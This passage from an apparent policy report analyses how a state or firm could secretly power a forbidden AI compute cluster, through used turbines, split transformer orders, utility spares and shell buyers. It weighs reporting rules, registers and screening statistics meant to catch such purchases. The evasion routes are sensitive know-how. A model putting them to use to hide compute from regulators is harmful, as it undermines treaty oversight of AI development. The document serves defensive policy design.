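If the power plant's price doubled, the cluster's cost would rise from $4.3 billion to $4.8 billion, and a builder with a fixed budget would get about 10% less computing. The plant's price would have to rise more than fivefold to raise the cluster's cost by half. Doubling the price of the transformers alone would add 5% using Bernstein's figure for their share of the cost, or 0.5% using the illustrative prices.

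Ordinary developers already accept costs of this kind. Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this market, call it a "no-brainer" to pay twice as much, or lose 30% of efficiency, for faster deployment. They calculate that a leading AI company could earn back the price of its power plant in 20 days of selling access to its models. A hidden builder could not openly sell such access, but one willing to spend billions on a forbidden cluster would be unlikely to abandon it over another 12%.

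The risk of exposure deters the builder more than higher prices do. If the authority seized the whole cluster soon after completion, the builder would lose about $3.8 billion, so each percentage point of risk adds about $38 million to the builder's expected loss. Raising the chance of exposure by 13 percentage points would therefore add as much to the builder's expected costs as doubling the price of the power plant.

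Seizure works best if exposure comes early. If the servers lost their value evenly over five years, servers bought for $2.6 billion would be worth about $1 billion after three. By then, the builder might also have trained the model it wanted, and seizing the servers wouldn't undo that.

### What is a month of delay worth?

One way to value delay is to count the cost of idle capital. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of financing and ageing at 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking and 13% for the facility. In the reference case, that is $624 million a year for servers and networking and $156 million for the facility, or about $65 million a month in total. If the builder had the facility but had not yet bought the chips, the cost would be only $13 million a month.

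A hidden builder therefore has good reason to secure power before chips, unless it has to buy smuggled chips whenever they become available. This would help an authority, because the first equipment orders could come a year or more before the cluster starts running. Waiting is more expensive for a builder who already holds the chips if those chips age quickly. Epoch AI's model gives a cost of $13 million per megawatt a year if servers last three years instead of the lifespan it normally assumes, though that total includes running costs.

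The other common figure, from STL Partners' *Delays in data centre construction cost developers nearly USD15mn per month* (2025), is $14.2 million a month for a typical 60 MW data center in the United States, which scales to about $24 million for 100 MW. In the consultancy's example, a three-month delay cuts the project's internal rate of return, a measure of yearly profitability, from 17.1% to 12.6%.

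This figure comes from a commercial source, an STL Partners report that recommends better project reporting as the remedy. Data Centre Magazine repeated it in an article promoting Maddox's transformers. The figure also measures a landlord's losses. Kaizen's *The $14.2 million question*, from another consultancy, divides it into $10.8 million of lost rent, $2.2 million of extra labour and overheads, and $1.2 million of penalties. A builder that uses its own cluster collects no rent and owes no tenant a penalty. However, the lost rent is a rough measure of what a data center is worth without chips. Scaled to 100 MW, the lost rent is $18 million a month, fairly close to Epoch AI's figure of $13 million for the idle facility.

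Market prices for computing are much higher. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that renting a gigawatt for a year costs about $12 billion at ordinary rates, but $30 billion to $50 billion for large clusters available within months. One public contract supports the higher range. The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google* reports that Google will pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $8,400 per chip. If each chip took 2.1 kilowatts, as in Schneider Electric's GB200 hall, 100 MW would power about 47,000 chips, which would rent for $390 million a month at that price.

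| What the builder loses | Value of a month for 100 MW |
|---|---|
| Use of the facility, before buying chips | $13 million |
| A landlord's rent, overruns and penalties | $24 million |
| Use of the facility and chips | $65 million |
| Rental at ordinary rates | $100 million |
| Rental of scarce, immediately available computing | $250–420 million |

The rental figures show what a builder would save by not having to rent the same computing, so they do not apply to a builder who would never risk renting. The cost of idle capital is a better guide for a hidden cluster, though a state that believed it was in a race might value a month far more highly.

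### How long do honest buyers wait?

A hidden builder loses time only if its cluster starts later than an honest builder's would, and honest builders often start late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the US data centers planned for 2026 to miss their opening dates or never open.

The grid connection often takes longest. Area Development, a magazine about choosing industrial sites, cites the property firm CBRE's finding that connections commonly take two to four years in core US markets. An honest builder who orders a large power transformer when applying for the connection waits about 29 months for it on average. Getting a transformer immediately would therefore save five months if the connection takes 24 months, and nothing if it takes 48. Used transformers and utility spares thus save much less time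 than manufacturers' lead times suggest.

A site with its own generators can avoid the wait for a grid connection. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts lead times at 18–36 months for aeroderivative turbines and 15–24 months for gas engines. Used or refurbished industrial turbines can arrive in under 12 months. The comparison below uses these figures instead of the six-year US average for new turbines.

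An air permit can take a year or more, even in states that issue them quickly. A builder trying to stay hidden could save that time by never applying, but would run a greater risk of exposure.

### The five routes compared

The table applies the four-part cost model to the 100 MW reference case. Dollar figures are in millions, and negative numbers are savings. The chances of exposure are invented because there are no data to estimate them from. The total leaves out delay because its value depends heavily on the builder.

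| Route | Price difference | Delay in months | Lost reliability and efficiency | Expected loss from exposure | Total before delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller generators | −175 to −75 | −21 to +6 | 10 to 70 | 190 to 570 (5–15% chance) | 25 to 565 |
| Split orders | 5 to 50 | 0 to +3 | 0 to 10 | 380 to 760 (10–20%) | 385 to 820 |
| Used turbines | −200 to −60 | −24 to +12 | 20 to 120 | 190 to 570 (5–15%) | 10 to 630 |
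| Used transformers | −5 to +5 | −5 to +6 | 5 to 10 | 75 to 380 (2–10%) | 75 to 395 |
| Utility spares | 0 to 16 | −5 to 0 | 0 to 5 | 380 to 1,140 (10–30%) | 380 to 1,160 |

Excluding the costs of exposure and delay, no route costs more than about $60 million, or 1.6% of the cluster's cost. Almost all of the total comes from the chances of exposure, which are invented, so the ranking is unreliable if those guesses are wrong.

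The routes only partly substitute for one another. Generators can replace a grid connection, while used transformers and utility spares mainly help a site that has one. A builder would also have to combine several routes to equip a whole site. Suppose it accepted a 10% chance of exposure through used turbines, 5% through used transformers and 15% through split orders for everything else. If these risks were independent, the combined chance of exposure would be 27%, and the expected loss about $1 billion.

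**Smaller generators.** Pandey and colleagues give the same price for gas engines and aeroderivative turbines, $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt installed. Small engines save money because they need less spare capacity. The reference case needs about 132 MW of them, compared with 200 MW of large turbines. Maintenance offsets little of this saving. If each of the 267 running engines needed minor servicing every 2,000 hours, an interval Pandey and colleagues use in an example, the site would need about 1,170 services a year. These would cost $12 million over five years at an illustrative $2,000 each. Fuel could add another $60 million if an honest builder would have used an efficient combined-cycle plant, assuming an illustrative gas price of $4 per million British thermal units.

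This route is also becoming more common. Holbrook and colleagues report that Anthropic and Meta have each agreed to deals of 300 to 500 MW with a supplier of half-megawatt gas generators. They also count 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier, so a hidden builder has more sellers to choose from.

**Split orders.** The price difference is based on the builder losing a bulk discount of 2–10% on its power infrastructure (an invented range). The delay depends on whether the cluster needs all its transformers before it can start. Cushman & Wakefield gives lead times of 68 to 113 weeks for pad-mounted transformers. If every time in that range were equally likely, on average one supplier would deliver after 90 weeks and the last of four independent suppliers after 104. Splitting the order would therefore delay a cluster that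 needed every transformer by about three months, but would cause almost no delay for one that opened room by room, because the average transformer would arrive no later than with a single supplier.

In the earlier example, the chance of at least one suspicion report was 36% with 22 sales and 70% with 60. If the authority traced one in four of these cases to the right site, the chance of exposure would be 9–18%.

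**Used turbines.** At Reuters' prices, 100 MW of well-maintained used turbines costs $30 million to $100 million less than 100 MW of new ones. The reference case has 200 MW including its spare turbine, so it would save $60 million to $200 million. But the discount may be shrinking. IRMI, which publishes research for the insurance industry, reports that used GE Frame 7 turbines, a common heavy-duty model, rose in value by 300% over 24 months, while new equivalents had risen by 250% since 2024. If both figures cover the same period, a used turbine that once cost 60% of the new price would now cost about 69% of it.

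The estimate for lost reliability assumes 0.5–2% more downtime than with new turbines, an invented figure. At $65 million a month, that downtime would cost $20 million to $78 million over five years. The top of the range also includes about $43 million for transport and restoration, based on Hallador's costs. Delay can matter more than any of these costs, since starting a year late would cost $780 million at the same monthly value.

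**Used transformers.** No reliable public price for used transformers was found, so the table uses a range of 30% either side of the illustrative $18 million for new ones. The risk of failure matters more. Suppose each of two large used transformers has a 5% chance of failing in a year, and a replacement takes 128 weeks. The chance that one fails and the other also fails before the replacement arrives is about 1.2% for each year of operation. The site would then be without grid power for about 15 months on average, so the expected loss is about $11 million a year. If the builder can find a third transformer, buying it for $4 million would remove most of that risk and so make up for the old insulation.

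**Utility spares.** The price range allows for a utility charging up to twice the new price, and for a second pair of large transformers if the spares' output voltage is too high for the site. The equipment is cheap compared with the cluster, but this route has the highest chance of exposure in the table because so many people would learn of the sale.

Honest buyers can get the savings in the table too, by choosing small generators or used turbines. The savings therefore show only that a builder can avoid a report on new, large machines without paying more.

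### Costs for a private firm

A private firm is the easiest builder to deter because it could lose the entire cluster if exposed. Its cheapest route, by the midpoints in the table, is used transformers, followed by smaller generators, used turbines, split orders and utility spares. The first three are so close that a small change in the assumptions could reorder them. Used transformers also require a grid connection, so the utility would have a record of the site.

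Financing could change the order too. Holbrook and colleagues describe lenders who want to see a long-term power contract with a reliable customer before they fund an on-site plant. A hidden firm could not show them such a contract without revealing the project, so it would probably have to pay the $500 million itself. Renting might reduce that sum, since some companies own generators and sell the power under contract. But the rental company would know where its machines were and might expect to run them.

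### Costs for a state without its own makers

For a state that imports its equipment, utility spares could move from last place to near the top of the ranking. If the state controls the utility and can keep its staff quiet, the chance of exposure (an invented figure) might fall to 2–10%, the same range as for used transformers. The total cost, before counting delay, would then be about $75 million to $400 million.

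Used turbines and smaller generators would come next, because importing them creates customs and shipping records. Splitting orders would remain difficult if every foreign supplier had to report, because each shell buyer would need a credible reason to send equipment to the same country.

A cheaper option would be to buy from a country that has not joined the reporting system. According to Caixin's machine-written summary, Chinese power equipment sells for 20–30% less than competitors' equipment and arrives faster. The summary also describes growing sales to Saudi Arabia, whose share of China's power-equipment exports rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 5.3% in 2025. These are ordinary sales, but they show that if China stayed out of the reporting system, importing states would still have a large, inexpensive source of equipment.

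The consequences of exposure are also harder to estimate in dollars for a state. No foreign authority could simply seize the cluster, but the state might face sanctions or an attack on the site, and a rival might leave the treaty in response. The losses could be far more than $3.8 billion, or very little if other governments chose not to act.

### Costs for a state with its own makers

A state with its own equipment makers may not need any of the five routes, because it can tell domestic factories not to report its orders. China, with a reported 60% of the world's transformer capacity, is the clearest example. The 160 MVA of unit transformers in the reference case would be a tiny order for an industry of that size.

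China is weaker in gas turbines. According to Caixin's summary, it lags technologically in heavy-duty models, and Dongfang Electric made the first export of Chinese-developed ones, to a customer in Kazakhstan, only in November. But a 100 MW cluster does not need a heavy-duty turbine.

Construction is also cheaper in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes it costs $6 million per megawatt there and $10 million in the United States, a saving of $400 million for 100 MW. If the price of an on-site power plant doubled, that saving would cover most of the increase.

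Chips are a tighter limit than transformers. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400 MW data center filled with Huawei's CloudMatrix384 systems would do about half as much training work as one filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Matching the Nvidia data center with Huawei's systems would take roughly 1.9 times as much power, and so about 124 unit transformers instead of 64. With Nvidia's H200 chips, it would take only about 9% more power. These figures are rough, and ChinaTalk's hardware prices are well below Epoch AI's. They also assume that the builder can get enough chips, but ChinaTalk reports that some Chinese data centers stand idle partly because they lack advanced ones. If a state is short of advanced chips, a missing transformer is unlikely to delay its hidden cluster.

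## Which reporting rules would catch these purchases, and how many false alarms would they raise?

Even doubling the price of the equipment would add little to the cost of a hidden cluster, so a reporting rule has to deter builders mainly by making them more likely to be caught. The table compares five possible rules, assuming that the builder is a private firm, sellers obey the law and delivery addresses are true.

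| Rule | Smaller generators | Split orders | Used turbines | Used transformers | Utility spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals by site and beneficial owner | Closed | Closed | Open if only makers report | Open if only makers report | Open |
| Suspicion reports of any size | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed |
| Duties on brokers, refurbishers and dealers | Open | Open | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Open unless a broker handles the sale |
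| Register of large units | Open | Closed for large units | Closed | Closed for large units | Closed for sales |
| Notice of released spares | Open | Open | Open | Open | Closed |

### Totals by site and owner

Under this aggregation rule, sellers would report every sale above a low floor, such as 1 MVA (illustrative), and the authority would add up sales across suppliers. It would investigate if the total delivered to one site reached a limit, whoever the buyers were, or if one beneficial owner's total purchases did, wherever they were delivered. If the rule only combined purchases that shared both a site and an owner, four shell buyers with concealed owners could each have a separate total at one address.

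The site total is meant to catch a cluster built in one place. The 64 unit transformers in the reference case come to 160 MVA, far above a site limit of 17.5 MVA. The owner total is meant to catch clusters spread over many sites. If a builder divided the same 100 MW among twenty sites, each would need four unit transformers, or 10 MVA, and stay below the site limit. The owner's total would be 200 MVA, but the authority would see it only if it could trace the shell buyers to their owner.

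Three details affect how well the totals work:

- The totals should run over at least three years instead of one.
- Each type of equipment needs its own total. The same power passes through a large power transformer and then a unit transformer, so adding the two together would make a site look much bigger than it is.
- The floor should apply to all of a customer's purchases from one seller. Otherwise a builder could buy 450-kilowatt gas generators two at a time and equip the reference case in 134 sales that nobody reported.

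### Suspicion reports with no size limit

A rule could also require sellers to report any sale that gave them reason for suspicion, whatever the size of the order. Splitting an order would then not be enough to avoid a report. If the rule covered workshops, hauliers and utilities as well as makers, it would apply to all five routes. It would not fully close any of them, because a builder with a convincing story might never arouse suspicion.

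The reports help only if sellers suspect hidden builders more often than honest ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that sellers report 2% of orders regardless of who placed them. In a year with 50,000 honest orders, they would file 1,000 reports on honest buyers and about one on a hidden cluster that made 60 purchases. The authority would do as well picking orders at random. If sellers instead reported 0.2% of honest orders and still 2% of the hidden cluster's, they would file only 100 reports on honest buyers.

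A badly written rule would lead sellers to report almost every unfamiliar customer, because they could be fined for missing a hidden builder but would lose nothing by filing a needless report. The rule should therefore list specific warning signs, such as a buyer that won't name the final site or can't explain where its gas or grid connection will come from. Sellers would also need protection from lawsuits over confidentiality. US law already gives banks this protection and forbids them to tell customers about reports of suspicious activity.

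### Brokers, refurbishers and dealers

To cover the secondary market, the authority would have to extend reporting to companies that trade, broker or restore used equipment. Dealers should report when a unit leaves their yard, and workshops and sellers of major parts should report too.

If a seller, a broker and a workshop each reported the same 50 MW turbine, the authority might count 150 MW. Including serial numbers in the reports would prevent this. It would also help the authority spot missing reports, such as when a workshop reports restoring a turbine that nobody reported selling.

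A factory that sells an old transformer directly to a builder is not a dealer, so the reporting duty would also have to cover one-off sellers of large equipment. It would still miss a builder who bought an entire power station, or bought the company that owned it.

### A register of large units

A register could deal with those cases. It would list the serial number, rating, location and beneficial owner of each turbine or transformer above a certain size, say 10 MVA. The old and new owners would both have to notify the authority of a transfer, as they do in many countries when a car changes hands. An owner who sold a unit without giving notice would still be responsible for it and would have to explain its absence at the next inspection. If a change of beneficial owner counted as a transfer, the register would also cover the purchase of a whole company.

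If the register held 40,000 units and 2% changed hands each year (both figures are invented), the authority would receive 800 notices a year, few enough to read them all. Owning an unregistered turbine would also be easier to prosecute than structuring, because it would be an offence whatever the owner intended.

However, somebody would first have to count the units already installed or in storage, and owners could leave some out. They could also report a unit as scrapped and then sell it, so the authority would need proof of scrapping. The register would also have to work alongside site totals, because unit transformers are too small for it.

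### Notice when a utility releases a spare

A register would record the sale of a utility's spare, but not a spare that the utility kept and installed for a new customer, because the owner would not change. A separate rule could require notice whenever a spare left the reserve, stating its new location and the customer and load it would supply. The rule should also cover hot spares and transformers moved from less important substations.

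Utilities could have, say, 30 days to file the notice, so that it doesn't delay repairs after a storm. A utility replacing a failed transformer could include the failed unit's serial number. The authority could then concentrate on releases that didn't follow a failure. These would include many ordinary new connections, which the customer's name and load would usually explain. But a state that controlled the utility could tell it not to file.

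### How many flags would be right?

Under all these rules, most records would be about honest buyers, so the authority would need a way to choose which orders to investigate. Suppose sellers report 50,000 orders in a year, 20 of them for a hidden cluster. A screening program flags 80% of the cluster's orders and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These rates are invented, and no public measurements exist for orders of electrical equipment.

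Correct flags: 0.80 × 20 = 16

False alarms: 0.01 × 49,980 ≈ 500

Share of flags that are right: 16 / (16 + 500) ≈ 3%

Reducing false alarms improves the screen much more than catching a few extra hidden orders. Catching all 20 hidden orders would raise the share of flags that are right to only 3.8%. If the screen still caught 16, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03%, or one honest order in every 3,100, for half of the flags to be right.

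The screen could be useful even though only 3% of its flags are correct. If each flag took two working days to check (also an invented figure), 516 flags would occupy about five investigators for a year. The 16 correct flags all concern the same cluster, so the investigators need to recognise only one of them. If they had time to check only 50 flags, chosen at random, they would have about an 81% chance of including at least one of the 16. Their actual chance of finding the cluster would be lower, because a story that fooled the sellers might fool the investigators too. A well-prepared builder might also get all 20 orders past the screen.

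### Matching orders against declared sites

The authority could dismiss many false alarms by comparing delivery addresses with its list of declared clusters. Suppose this explains 300 of the 500, and utility connections and building permits for places such as factories and hospitals explain another 150. That would leave 50 unexplained.

| Stage | Correct flags | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
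| Screen alone | 16 | 500 | 3% |
| After matching with declared clusters | 16 | 200 | 7% |
| After also matching with utility and building records | 16 | 50 | 24% |
| The same, if four hidden orders give a declared cluster's address | 12 | 50 | 19% |

The last row shows why the authority should check quantities as well as addresses. Under the reference case's assumptions, a declared cluster with 20 MW of computing needs about 33 MVA of unit transformers. If it received 100 MVA, the owner should have to explain whether it was expanding, holding spares or passing equipment on.

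Grouping the flags by site would also help. If the 16 correct flags shared one address and the 50 false alarms were spread over 40 others, the authority would have 41 sites to check and could start with the one that had 16 unexplained orders. But matching depends on complete declarations, because an honest owner who forgot to declare a cluster would look much like a hidden builder until someone asked.

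### Why a lower threshold can make the screen worse

If an authority finds nothing and lowers the reporting threshold, most of the extra reports will probably be false alarms, because ordinary trade includes far more small orders than large ones, while a hidden cluster needs only a limited amount of equipment. The table applies the same screen at three thresholds, using invented order counts.

| Reporting threshold | Orders reported | Hidden orders among them | Correct flags | False alarms | Share right |
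|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MVA | 50,000 | 20 | 16 | 500 | 3.1% |
| 2.5 MVA | 400,000 | 60 | 48 | 4,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 MVA | 2,000,000 | 80 | 64 | 20,000 | 0.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 2.5 MVA triples the number of hidden orders reported but increases the total number of reported orders eightfold. At 2.5 MVA, the authority has reports of most of the cluster's purchases. Lowering the threshold to the next level adds only 20 hidden orders and 1.6 million ordinary ones.

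A high threshold could miss every hidden order. If the builder kept every order below 10 MVA, the 50,000 reports would include none of them. The authority could instead collect reports of small sales but flag only sites whose totals reached a limit. Suppose the 400,000 orders went to 100,000 sites, 3,000 of which reached the limit, and other records explained all but 100 of those. The authority would then have 100 sites to check instead of about 4,000 flagged orders. Low thresholds are therefore much more useful for calculating site totals than for flagging individual orders.

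### Executive Order 14420

The closest recent US measure is Executive Order 14420, which President Trump signed on 26 August 2026 and which concerns the foreign supply of grid equipment. The Federal Register published the official text, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), under a new number, 14421. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) confirms that both numbers refer to the same order.

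The order bans buying, importing, transferring or installing foreign-produced equipment for the bulk-power system, which is roughly the high-voltage grid and the power stations that keep it reliable. The ban applies only if the Secretary of Energy determines that the equipment, or a related part, software or service, comes from a company tied to a covered country and that the transaction poses an unacceptable risk, such as sabotage or supply disruption. The law firm Mayer Brown's *New Restrictions on Foreign-Sourced Power Equipment* (2026) counts 24 covered countries. According to Martin's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (2026), China is the only one that typically supplies a wide range of power equipment.

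The order does not require sellers to report their customers, and it mentions AI only as one reason the country needs more electricity. Mayer Brown sees the order's main target as foreign actors who might use equipment's communications functions to steal data or take control of a power system. Officials would therefore trace equipment to the companies that made it, while supplier reporting would trace it to the site that uses it. An American-made transformer with no parts or software from a covered country could go to an unknown shell company without raising any issue under the order.

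The order can apply to used equipment because it makes no distinction between new and used, and a resale inside the United States could count as an acquisition or a transfer. But it defines foreign-produced equipment as anything not "manufactured, produced, or assembled" in the United States, so it is unclear whether a Chinese transformer rewound in an American workshop still counts as foreign-produced. The Energy Department has asked for comments on how the definition should apply to refurbishment, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). Used turbines from German or Japanese makers would normally fall outside the ban, even if the buyer is secretive.

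Much of a cluster's other equipment may also fall outside the order, which covers substation transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, turbines, and large, small and backup generators, but excludes facilities for local distribution. Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) notes that many small generators operate on local networks, so their inclusion is hard to reconcile with that exclusion. According to National Law Review, the boundary between local distribution and facilities serving data centers is likely to be a central issue when the department writes its rules. A cluster with its own generators and no grid connection might be outside the order entirely, because the definition of the bulk-power system centers on an interconnected transmission network.

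The department can also set conditions on covered equipment that owners installed before the order, including requirements to identify, monitor or remove it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises owners to prepare for information requests and inventories. According to the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), the department has asked which details owners record about installed equipment, which are commonly missing, and how to estimate a unit's origin without them. The answers could help in designing a register of large units, but an inventory limited to foreign supply risks would leave out much of the equipment a hidden builder could use.

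The department appears not to have issued an implementing rule by early November 2026. It published a request for information on 9 September, with comments due a month later, and has until about 24 December to issue rules. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the department could make decisions about individual transactions before then. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that industry groups supported the order's aim but objected to restrictions based on geography instead of what equipment does. The order's duration is also uncertain. The Trump administration issued a similar order in May 2020, but Clifford Chance notes that it was never fully implemented and that the next administration withdrew it.

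### Honest buyers, small dealers and foreign sellers

A reporting duty would record many honest buyers, who now use the same resale markets that a hidden builder might. In the false-alarm example, one order in 2,500 belongs to the hidden cluster. If half of the cluster's orders and a quarter of the honest ones were second-hand, about one second-hand order in 1,250 would belong to the cluster. If both groups bought second-hand equally often, the authority would learn nothing from knowing that an order was second-hand. Equal rates could become more likely if Executive Order 14420 restricts the supply of new equipment and more honest buyers turn to used machines from other countries.

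The authority should therefore record second-hand sales without treating them as suspicious, and question only purchases that don't match a declared site or a known load. An honest buyer would then have to provide some information but not wait for approval. The executive order lets the Energy Department pre-qualify vendors and equipment, and a reporting rule could similarly pre-qualify utilities and declared developers. It should still include their purchases in the site totals, or a hidden builder could use one of them as an intermediary.

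Small dealers have a stronger complaint because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on how much they sell. If software, training and legal advice cost $20,000 a year (an invented figure), a dealer with $2 million in sales would spend 1% of its revenue, compared with 0.02% for a company with $100 million. Exempting small dealers would solve this, but hidden builders could then buy from them without being reported. Exempting small units and giving every dealer a free online form would be safer. The rules could also require buyers to prove who owns them, so that dealers wouldn't have to investigate.

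There is little public evidence on what these duties would cost. Comments on the executive order may include some, since the department asked about effects on small businesses and, according to McGuireWoods, wants to hear from distributors and resellers. However, commenters were answering questions about foreign supply risks, so their estimates might not apply to reporting every customer.

Foreign sellers are the hardest problem. A country can regulate imports without controlling the seller, as the executive order does by applying to people and property under US jurisdiction. A reporting rule could likewise require an importer to name the final site and beneficial owner before customs released a turbine. That would help find clusters inside the country but not abroad.

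To catch purchases in non-member countries, member countries could make their own manufacturers report exports to non-members. They could also require foreign makers to report all their sales as a condition of selling in member countries. A maker with plenty of customers elsewhere might stop selling in member countries instead, especially during a shortage. None of the five rules would catch equipment that a state secretly bought from its own manufacturers.
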